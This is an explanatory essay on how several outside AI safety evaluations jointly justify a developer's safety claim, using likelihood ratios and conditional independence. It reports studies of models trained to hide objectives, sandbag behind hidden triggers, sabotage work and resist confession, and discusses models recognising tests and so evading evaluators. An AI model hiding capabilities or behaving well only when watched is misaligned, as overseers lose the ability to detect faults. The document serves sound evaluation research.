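# How several independent safety evaluations can jointly justify an AI developer's safety claim

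## What does it mean for outside evaluations to justify a developer's safety claim?

A safety claim is a conclusion that an AI developer states about one of its systems, such as that a chatbot's safeguards stop people without training from getting dangerous help. A claim precise enough to test covers one version of the system, one use and one period. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic support their claims with their own tests and, increasingly, with reports from outside evaluators, which are people or organizations that test a system or review the developer's evidence about it. To justify a claim is to give good enough reason to accept it ("warrant" means the same here). An outside report can support a claim strongly or hardly at all, depending on what the evaluator did and how likely it was to notice a problem.

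Safety-critical industries were using safety cases before modern AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers of the most capable AI systems should likewise be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

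### What a safety claim contains

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through such an argument for a hypothetical developer. Its top claim is that an AI assistant, with its safeguards on, does not raise expected large-scale harm above a set threshold. The argument focuses on misuse by "novices", who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Most of the evidence comes from a red team, a group the developer pays or otherwise rewards for getting past the safeguards. The red team works through a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how much time each member needs to get them answered, then uses a model to estimate risk from those times.

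The top claim depends on a tree of smaller ones, and the red team's result is only useful if several of them hold. The list of requests has to resemble what real misusers would ask for. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than the ones in use. Red team members should be more competent, on average, than the novices they stand in for, and the model has to behave in the test as it does in deployment. The top claim also depends on the developer's promises to notice when risk rises and reduce it in time (Clymer and colleagues use one month as a stand-in). An outside red team that fails to break the safeguards strengthens one part of this tree, but its result is not evidence that the developer will quickly fix vulnerabilities that appear later.

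### Why the developer's own evidence leaves doubt

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why internal testing tends to fall short. First, developers cannot fully anticipate the risks of what they build, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Second, the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release also has an incentive to release it, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early.

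These two problems need different solutions. A skilled outsider can help with limited ability even if the developer pays them and the two are on friendly terms. Misaligned incentives call for someone who loses nothing by reporting bad news and is also skilled enough to find it. Anthropic asks for both expertise and independence in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It also explains that it cannot publish everything for the public to judge, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Most people who rely on a safety claim will therefore never see the evidence and have to rely on someone who has.

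Outside evaluators start at a disadvantage because in-house teams know their system far better and usually have more time with it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

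### Who the outside evaluators are

Some evaluators are government bodies. The best documented is the UK's AI Security Institute, which described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it changed its name in February 2025. It runs automated question sets and gives models tools and multi-step tasks, such as finding a "flag" hidden on a target computer. Its domain experts act as red teams, probing models by hand. This tests a model more deeply but less broadly, and the experts usually try each scenario only once. The institute also runs uplift studies, which compare people who have AI help with people who have, for example, only an internet search. Similar bodies exist elsewhere, and NAAIMES (2026), a network linking Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, works on common approaches to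 measurement.

OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its testing partnerships with two government bodies, the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, led to concrete improvements in its systems.

There are few private evaluators, perhaps dozens of organisations worldwide. They include METR, a nonprofit that measures how much work models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for "scheming", where a model hides what it is trying to do. Some now work as embedded evaluators, spending a period inside a developer with access to internal models, records or staff.

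None of these bodies can certify a model as safe, but their evaluations give evidence, and the useful question is how much. The AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for certification when it wrote its account, and the evaluators NPR interviewed in September 2026 were hardly more confident. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. He also thought the findings could be very meaningful, and cited strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue very long-term goals.

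### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, identifies three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Each function supports a safety claim in a different way.

**Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might re-run the developer's tests, ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology, or trace the reasoning from test results to the decision to release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an example. When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, a model with openly available weights, it retrained the model adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside groups have the infrastructure to repeat that, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review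 its methods and results instead. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

A confirming report makes the developer's evidence more trustworthy but adds little new evidence. If OpenAI's retraining had missed some way of producing a dangerous model, reviewers who suspected the gap could have pointed it out, but they ran no experiment of their own that might have revealed it. The Forum acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test, and that documents describe how a safeguard was meant to work, which may differ from how it does work.

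The Forum uses **robustness** to mean testing the claim by a method that the developer did not use. Examples include METR's own task suites, Apollo's tests for scheming, and most red teaming. Because such a test could count against the claim, passing it provides new evidence, and the Forum holds that confidence grows when several parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. It is less clear how much confidence should grow, since the result depends heavily on the testers' skill and some of the most dangerous attacks may surface only after release, when many more people are looking for them.

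**Supplementation** brings outside experts into the developer's own assessment. OpenAI recruited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that answer any request, and to score how much the models would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. This can greatly improve the developer's evidence, but the panel's work is then part of that evidence, so treating it as a separate outside verdict counts it twice.

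A developer could therefore list three outside partners when only one of them went looking for a fault by its own means.

### Odds, and how a report changes them

A report's value as evidence depends on how much it should change the odds that a system has a serious fault. Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a one in five chance of a fault means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds held before the report arrives (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio gives the odds held afterwards (the posterior odds). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the fault exists, divided by its probability if the fault does not exist.

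posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the prior odds of a fault are 1 to 4, and an evaluator submits a clean report, meaning that it looked for a fault and found none. This evaluator would submit a clean report 40% of the time if the system had a fault and 80% of the time if it were sound. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, so the posterior odds are 1 to 8. The chance of a fault has dropped from 20% to about 11%.

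Counting gives the same result. Of 100 such systems, 20 have a fault, and 8 of those get a clean report. Of the 80 without a fault, 64 get a clean report. So 8 of the 72 clean reports are wrong, which is about 11%.

People will disagree about the prior odds, and a sceptic who starts at even odds will end up more worried than someone who starts at 1 to 4. But they can agree on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the report should change those odds. If an evaluator would give a clean report whether or not the safety claim was true, the ratio is 1 and the report gives no one a reason to change their odds.

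The ratio also shows that finding no fault is good evidence that there is none if the search would very likely have found one. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety reasoning, and it is a flaw when the search was so weak that it would probably have missed a fault.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Developers, evaluators and journalists all use the word "independent", and they often mean different things by it.

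In everyday use, an independent evaluation is one **free from the developer's influence**. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, a developer should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, payment should not depend on the findings, and the evaluator should keep full editorial control. Brundage and colleagues think that banning payment by result is not enough on its own, because an evaluator may still suspect that future work or access depends on pleasing the client. Complete freedom from influence is hard to achieve in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

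By "methodological independence", the Frontier Model Forum means **difference of method**. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, the philosophers of science Stegenga and Menon (2017) describe a closely related idea, "ontic independence", in which lines of evidence depend on different materials, assumptions or theories.

**Conditional independence** belongs to probability theory. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the fault exists, one report tells us nothing further about the other. The condition matters because any two competent evaluators will tend to agree, simply because both are responding to the same system. What counts is whether their mistakes go together. For two evaluators X and Y, conditional independence requires that

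P(X and Y both report clean, given a fault) = P(X reports clean, given a fault) × P(Y reports clean, given a fault)

and likewise given no fault. If each of them misses half of all faults, and conditional independence holds, both miss a fault a quarter of the time. If they always miss the same ones, both miss it half the time, and the second report was a waste of money. Conditional independence is also what lets a reader multiply the odds by X's likelihood ratio and then by Y's.

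An evaluator can have one kind of independence without another. A government institute that re-runs a developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring owes the developer nothing, but it uses the same method, so an error in the scoring rules would mislead both of them. OpenAI's outside laboratories use their own methods but are less independent of the company. OpenAI never makes their payment contingent on results, but it reviews and approves what they publish. It also chooses which of its staff Apollo's embedded assessors may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

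People disagree about a company's internal reviewers for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum says these reviewers can carry out open-ended assessments if they are separate enough from the teams that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues think internal audits alone are not independent enough to give credible assurance. Both can be right, since the Forum is talking about fresh methods and Brundage and colleagues about conflicts of interest.

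Conditional independence is the hardest kind to see from outside, because two evaluators can have separate funding and different tests and still be wrong for the same reason. This could happen if a model recognises when someone is testing it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. The model answered correctly anyway, so there was little sign that it was underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment evaluation, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. If a future model did change its behaviour when it recognised a test, it could fool every evaluator whose tests it recognised, even if they were funded separately.

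Conversely, two evaluators' reports can be conditionally independent even if the evaluators share an employer and a method. For example, two contractors on the developer's payroll might each draw prompts at random from the same large pool, looking for a fault that a known share of the prompts would trigger. One contractor's bad luck would not change the other's chance of finding the fault.

Philosophers have found the same gaps between these ideas. Stegenga and Menon argue that ontic independence, as people usually understand it, is not enough to justify inferring from diverse evidence that a hypothesis is more probable. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach argues that probabilistic independence fails to capture the kind of diversity that makes a result robust. He prefers an account on which diverse evidence is valuable because it eliminates rival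 explanations.

### An invented case

In a simple numerical example, a developer claims that its safeguards have no serious fault. Before any outside testing, a serious fault is as likely as not, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Three evaluators then test the safeguards. Their detection rates, meaning their probabilities of finding a serious fault if one exists, are 0.9 for evaluator A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. A finding counts only after someone has reproduced it, which removes false alarms, so all three are certain to report no fault if none exists.

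All three report clean.

Real evaluators almost never know their detection rates this exactly. The AI Security Institute treats it as an open scientific question how fully its tests can draw out a model's capabilities, and an evaluator that cannot answer that question can hardly quantify what it misses. The invented rates set this uncertainty aside, but they do not settle whether A, B and C are conditionally independent. The developer can truthfully announce that three outside evaluators found nothing, and it could say the same if all three were as weak as C, or if B and C could only find faults that A would find anyway.

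## How much is one evaluator's report worth?

The value of a clean report depends on how much more likely it is to come from a sound system than from a faulty one. In the invented case, evaluator A misses a serious fault 10% of the time and never raises a false alarm, so a faulty system is 0.1 times as likely as a sound one to get a clean report. This likelihood ratio of 0.1 lowers the odds of a fault from 1:1 to 1:10, a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%.

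The same calculation for B and C, taking each report on its own, gives much weaker results:

| Evaluator | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean report | Chance of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 28.6% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 41.2% |

C's clean report is evidence, but few people would release a system on the strength of it.

False alarms also matter, though the invented case leaves them out. Suppose A still caught 90% of faults but also objected to 85% of sound systems. It would then pass 10% of faulty systems and 15% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.67. After a clean report from A, the chance of a fault would be 40%, about the same as after C's report. An evaluator's competence is therefore its ability to distinguish faulty systems from sound ones.

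### What a clean run of prompts can establish

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out this ratio for the simplest kind of clean report, where a tester sends a model a fixed list of prompts and gets no harmful answers. If a model answers harmfully to a share p of prompts, one prompt passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent trials, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Now compare an unsafe model with harm rate p₁ to an acceptable one with a lower harm rate p₀:

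likelihood ratio of zero failures = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose the unsafe model answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one half as often. The unsafe model then has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 520 prompts, and the acceptable one has a 77% chance, so the ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.77. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, a perfect score leaves a 43.5% chance that the model is the unsafe one. That makes a perfect score weaker evidence than C's report.

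The result depends heavily on how rare the harm is. In each row below, the acceptable model is half as harmful as the unsafe one.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Ratio after 520 clean prompts | Chance that the model is unsafe, from even odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 6.8% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 43.5% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49.3% | 46,049 |
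| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the largest factor by which one result could move the odds within a given budget. Rescoring or reformatting the same results cannot raise it. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, even a perfect run cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare, since nobody has good measurements. If one is, the safety claim will need a different kind of evidence rather than a longer list of prompts.

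These numbers are weak partly because Kaur compared harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, which are hard to tell apart. A developer who claims "we halved the rate of harmful answers" does have to distinguish them, but one who claims that a particular fault is absent has an easier job. In that case the sound model never fails, so the ratio after 520 clean prompts is 0.59 and the chance of a fault drops to 37.3%. The detection rate is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a prompt triggers the fault and n is the number of prompts. For a fault that one prompt in 1,000 would trigger, matching C takes about 360 prompts, matching B about 920 and matching A about 2,300.

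Kaur's formula also implies that even a test that finds a harmful answer can be evidence that a model is acceptable. If the unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 prompts and the acceptable one to 1 in 200, we would expect about five harmful answers in 520 prompts from the unsafe model and two or three from the acceptable one, so finding exactly one favors the acceptable model. This only works when the claim is about a rate. If the claim is that a model cannot produce some dangerous output at all, one reproduced example refutes it. Failed attempts to produce that output don't come close to proving the claim, however many there are.

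### Why a high attack success rate says little

Red teams usually adapt their attacks rather than work from a fixed list, and they often publish the share that succeeded. Kaur's analysis also covers red teams if we replace the harm rates with two "elicitation rates": how often the whole procedure gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and how often it does so from an acceptable one.

Kaur measures the resulting evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9. That single trial divides the odds by nine, which is 3.17 bits. The fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide the same evidence, at harm rates of 0.001 for unsafe models and 0.0005 for acceptable ones.

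Another campaign might succeed against unsafe models at just as high a rate, 90%, but also succeed against 85% of acceptable ones. Five such campaigns that all failed would together supply only 2.92 bits. If both rates were 90%, a failed campaign would supply nothing. Reproducing the findings does not fix this, because a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) can be reproducible and still be found in nearly every model, including those that meet their safety claims.

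Kaur chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them on any real red team. The second rate is especially hard to get, because somebody has to run the procedure on models already known to be acceptable. When only an upper limit is available, Kaur suggests using it, which errs toward understating the evidence.

### What counts as one trial

This arithmetic assumes independent trials, and it is easy to count too many. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

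Fixed lists have a milder version of the problem, because many of their prompts tend to share a template. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. After the clean run in the first example, the chance that the model is the unsafe one would then be roughly 48% instead of 43.5%.

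A published number can leave the unit unclear. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were bad. As Kaur points out, users receive responses, so the rate that matters to them is the rate per response, which can't be calculated from the card.

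Even a correct count covers only the kinds of prompt in the test. If real attackers use other kinds, a clean run puts no upper bound on how often they will succeed.

### Testing evaluators on planted faults

Measuring an evaluator's detection rate requires having it test systems with known faults. Kaur calls such a system a positive control and notes that laboratories routinely build them but almost never publish how often their tests detect the faults.

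Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit biases in this scoring and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not.

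Three of the four human teams succeeded, a detection rate of 75%, but with only four attempts on one model, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. If we start from even odds that a model has a fault and ignore false alarms, a clean report from a team like these could leave anywhere from less than a 1% chance of a fault to a 45% chance. The team that failed had the least access, which may be the most useful result, and the average doesn't show it.

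Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat because nobody can play twice once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that auditors vary in skill and that there are too few experts for meaningful statistics. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing. Its investigator agent solved the same game 13% of the time, and 42% when a further process pooled the findings of many runs. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic also used the game to develop them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a copy of the planted model for others to practise on, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

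*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test set of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess. An AI investigator talks to a model and then gets ten guesses at what is wrong. With ordinary chat access, the investigator was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58% with the best additional tool, which has a second model write many varied text openings for the suspect model to continue.

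These are detection rates under generous conditions. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so we can't measure how often an investigator would raise a false alarm on a sound model. We need that rate as well to calculate a likelihood ratio.

Two later games did include sound models, with very different results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two were "sandbagging", or concealing their abilities, by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were sound, although two of those had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which was which. It caught one sandbagger but wrongly suspected all three sound models. The only model it judged fit to deploy, called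 Cedar, was the other sandbagger.

The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct example brought out its real ability, and the team identified it as a sandbagger. But the team became less sure about the sandbagger it had caught before, and ended up classifying two of the five models correctly.

By contrast, the auditor in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) correctly judged all five models within two hours. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work and two were benign. The auditor, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had help from an automated agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations. The agent alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, but averaging its scores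 over thousands of conversations hid that behaviour. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

The saboteurs in Anthropic's game didn't try to hide, while the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model convincingly, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither game was large enough to give reliable rates, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this about theirs.

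*ABSENTIA* (2026), which presents a tool for finding access-control flaws in web applications, uses a tidier method. It runs each tool on a version of the software with a known flaw, then on the version where the developers fixed it. A warning that persists after the fix counts as a false alarm. Because the tool's results vary, the experiment also repeats some runs five times and reports how often the tool finds a flaw in one run, in at least one of the five, and in all five. AI developers could copy this by giving evaluators the same safeguard before and after a repair, without telling them which version is which.

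On other test suites, *ABSENTIA* also uses Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This is a reasonable way to rank tools, but it doesn't measure how much a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw. A tool that catches 90% of flaws with 40% false alarms has a J of 0.5, and so does one that catches 55% with 5% false alarms. If the chance of a flaw is 50% before testing, a clean report lowers it to 14% with the first tool and 32% with the second.

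Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors who could only exchange messages with a model did much better when its written reasoning openly mentioned the planted bias (a correlation of 0.79). In AuditBench, success averaged 51.3% on models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confessing, but 22.2% on models that learned from example conversations and had the tougher training. Nobody knows which of these a natural fault would resemble, so a detection rate from one kind of planted fault could be off by a factor of two or more for natural faults.

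### Good at finding what?

An evaluator's detection rate varies with the fault. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave some investigators summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent. These investigators scored slightly lower overall than those with chat access alone (30.9% against 35.5%). But they identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat access alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, they succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60. Someone choosing by overall score would therefore pick the investigator that is worse at detecting deference to users' mistakes.

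An evaluator's strong record in one field is weak evidence of its ability in another. An evaluator that is excellent at finding software vulnerabilities may have a detection rate near zero for biological misuse, and its clean report on biology would then have a likelihood ratio near 1.

Access matters, as the fourth team in the first game found, but having a tool doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will use it well. Some AuditBench investigators had a tool that made the model continue any text they wrote, but in two thirds of those runs they never used it. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3% because it caused the models to produce false confessions, which the investigators then pursued.

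Time can matter just as much. The blue team in the sandbagging game did not find time to train its models on the hacking task where the second sandbagger was underperforming. Analysis after the game suggested that this training would probably have caught the sandbagger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a red team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all significantly change what it finds.

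Elicitation skill, the ability to draw out what a model can do, may be the hardest to judge from outside. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. A different team gave the same model better scaffolding (the tools and instructions that let it work through a task), and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Testers who stopped at 5% would have sincerely reported that the model was weak at this task.

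More recent models show the same effect. According to OpenAI, the AI Security Institute improved results on a simulated cyberattack by up to 59% when it raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Performance was still rising when the budget ran out. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound.

Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic than Kaur. They argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether anyone has drawn them out fully. Kaur's formula doesn't solve this problem, since it takes the elicitation rates as given, and a positive control is only useful if it resembles the model under test. For misuse, however, the evaluator only needs to draw out more of the model's capabilities than the attackers covered by the safety claim could,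 and Barnett and Thiergart agree that this is possible in principle. It is much more plausible against novices than against a government, and very hard if attackers can download the model and work on it for years.

### When the model recognises the test

Estimating detection rates from planted faults relies on the system behaving the same in tests as in use. If a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves well at those times, every evaluator's detection rate falls.

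Suppose the system in the invented case, if it has a fault, recognises half of all test campaigns and shows no sign of the fault in those. A's detection rate then drops from 0.9 to 0.45, and its clean report leaves a 35.5% chance of a fault instead of 9.1%. B's clean report leaves a 41.2% chance, as C's did before, and C's now leaves 45.9%.

A larger budget doesn't help much here. Even a perfect evaluator would find nothing in half of its campaigns, so its clean report could never have a likelihood ratio below 0.5 or leave less than a 33.3% chance of a fault. A is already close to that limit. If the model recognised every test, none of the three reports would provide any evidence about whether it has a fault.

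We don't know how large this effect is for current models, and we can't tell from signs of recognition alone, as GPT-5.5's correct answers in Apollo's test showed. We have better evidence that many tests are easy to recognise. Researchers at Anthropic asked a judge model to tell conversations with an automated auditor from real ones. In scenarios that tempt a model to cheat on its task, the judge mistook the audit for the real conversation only 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tools and code. In very implausible or high-stakes scenarios, the task itself made the conversation recognisable as a test.

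Another approach is to test a less capable copy of the suspect model. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, start from the idea that a weaker model might pick up a suspect model's bad behaviour without the skill to hide it. For each of 14 AuditBench models with planted behaviours, they trained a copy of the original, unmodified model to imitate the planted model's answers to ordinary questions. Under the most direct questioning, the planted models confessed in 22% of answers on average and their imitators in 65%. An AI auditor that saw three answers named at least the general topic of the hidden behaviour 78% of the time for the imitators, against 38% for the planted models.

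This may eventually recover some of the detection rate lost when models recognise tests, but the gains mostly vanished when the imitator came from a different base model. Prasanna and colleagues also ran the procedure with a model that had no planted behaviour, and for two of the 14 behaviours its imitator still appeared to confess in 16.5% of answers. None of the planted models recognises tests. According to Prasanna and colleagues, no existing planted model reliably evades audits strategically, so nobody can yet measure how well any evaluator does against a model that does.

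### Turning competence into a weight

Engineers and risk analysts have long had to decide how much to trust different experts. Roger Cooke's "classical model", set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), is a way to do this by testing them. Each expert answers the questions the analyst needs answered, along with test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives low, middle and high estimates of a quantity, usually the values they think it has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

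The model scores these answers in two ways. **Calibration** measures whether the truth falls within an expert's ranges as often as it should. A well-calibrated expert's range from low to high contains the truth about nine times in ten. **Informativeness** measures how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can be right by giving a very wide range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration is below a threshold get no weight.

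The blue team's results in the sandbagging game show why this could be useful for AI evaluators. In the first phase, the team put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three sound models and at 25% for Cedar. A reader who knew that record would discount the team's next confident verdict, although five models are too few to score any evaluator fairly.

Critics have questioned whether performance on the test questions predicts performance on the others. Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the weights should not be evaluated only on the questions used to set them. When he held out one question at a time, performance weights showed no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this method is biased because leaving out a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly.

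Colson and Cooke (2017) later used larger splits in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, setting weights on 80% of the questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on a score that combines calibration and informativeness. They were less well calibrated than equal weights on the held-out questions, but scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative. That tradeoff is good for many purposes, but less clearly so for a safety claim, where a narrow range that misses the truth can do more damage than a wide one that contains it.

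When evaluators give only a verdict, safe or unsafe, there is a simpler rule. Suppose an evaluator is right with probability p, whichever verdict is correct. Then its verdict multiplies the odds in favour of that verdict by p / (1 − p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best weight for its vote is

log(p / (1 − p))

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that these weights give a group the fewest mistakes if its members vote independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An evaluator who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 90% of the time gets more than five times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time, and so should outvote five such evaluators.

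Red teams rarely fit this formula exactly, because they are seldom equally reliable when a flaw exists and when none does. In the invented case, a reproduced finding from C is as conclusive as one from A, but their clean reports differ greatly in weight. The weight of a clean report is the logarithm of one over its likelihood ratio, which is 3.3 bits for A, 1.3 for B and 0.5 for C. Adding these weights gives the value of all three clean reports only if the evaluators are conditionally independent.

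## How much does a second evaluator add?

If A, B and C are conditionally independent, we can multiply their likelihood ratios. A faulty system would get three clean reports with probability 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.028, while a sound one would always get them. If we start from even odds, A's clean report lowers the chance of a fault to 9.1%, B's lowers it to 3.8%, and C's lowers it to 2.7%.

A developer that announces three clean reports more or less invites readers to do this multiplication. If the reports aren't conditionally independent, the result is wrong, usually in the developer's favour.

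### The jury theorem

The best-known argument for consulting more people, Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), relies on the same assumption. The theorem applies to a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. It assumes that each member is more likely than not to be right (competence) and that the votes are conditionally independent, given the true answer (independence). Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

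If the members aren't competent, the theorem's conclusion reverses and the majority is less reliable than a single member. For example, three members who are each right 40% of the time have a majority that is right only 35% of the time. Extra members may be useless if their votes aren't independent. If all 101 always vote the same way, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as any one of them.

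Majority voting would be a poor rule for red teams. C misses most faults, so it does worse than a coin toss on a faulty system. If the developer acted only when at least two of the three evaluators found a fault, it would catch 67% of faults, compared with 90% if it hired only A. If it acted on a reproduced finding from any one evaluator, it would catch 97%. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of clean reports fits this second rule but, like Condorcet's theorem, requires independence.

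### A shared blind spot

Suppose that none of the three evaluators can detect a particular 5% of the serious faults the system might have, perhaps because they all test in English and these faults appear only in other languages. Their overall detection rates are still 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so no one could spot the problem from their individual records.

Since A finds none of the invisible faults, its 90% must all come from the visible ones. It therefore finds 0.9 / 0.95 = 94.7% of visible faults and misses 5.3%. By the same calculation, B misses 36.8% of visible faults and C misses 68.4%. If their misses are independent for visible faults, all three miss a visible fault with probability

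0.053 × 0.368 × 0.684 = 0.013

To get the chance that all three miss a fault of any kind, we add the invisible ones:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.013 = 0.063

The odds of a fault after three clean reports are then 0.063 to 1, a probability of 5.9%. That is more than twice the earlier 2.7%. About four fifths of the 5.9% comes from faults that none of the evaluators could have found.

Hiring more evaluators with the same blind spot shrinks only the second term in that sum. Even an unlimited number would leave odds of 0.05 to 1, or a probability of 4.8%.

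If the shared blind spot covers 10% of faults and A finds 90% of all faults, A must find every fault outside the blind spot (0.9 / 0.9 = 1). B and C can't find anything that A would miss, so their clean reports add no evidence of safety.

| Share of faults invisible to all three | After A | After A and B | After A, B and C | Limit with unlimited evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 0% |
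| 1% | 9.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 9.1% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

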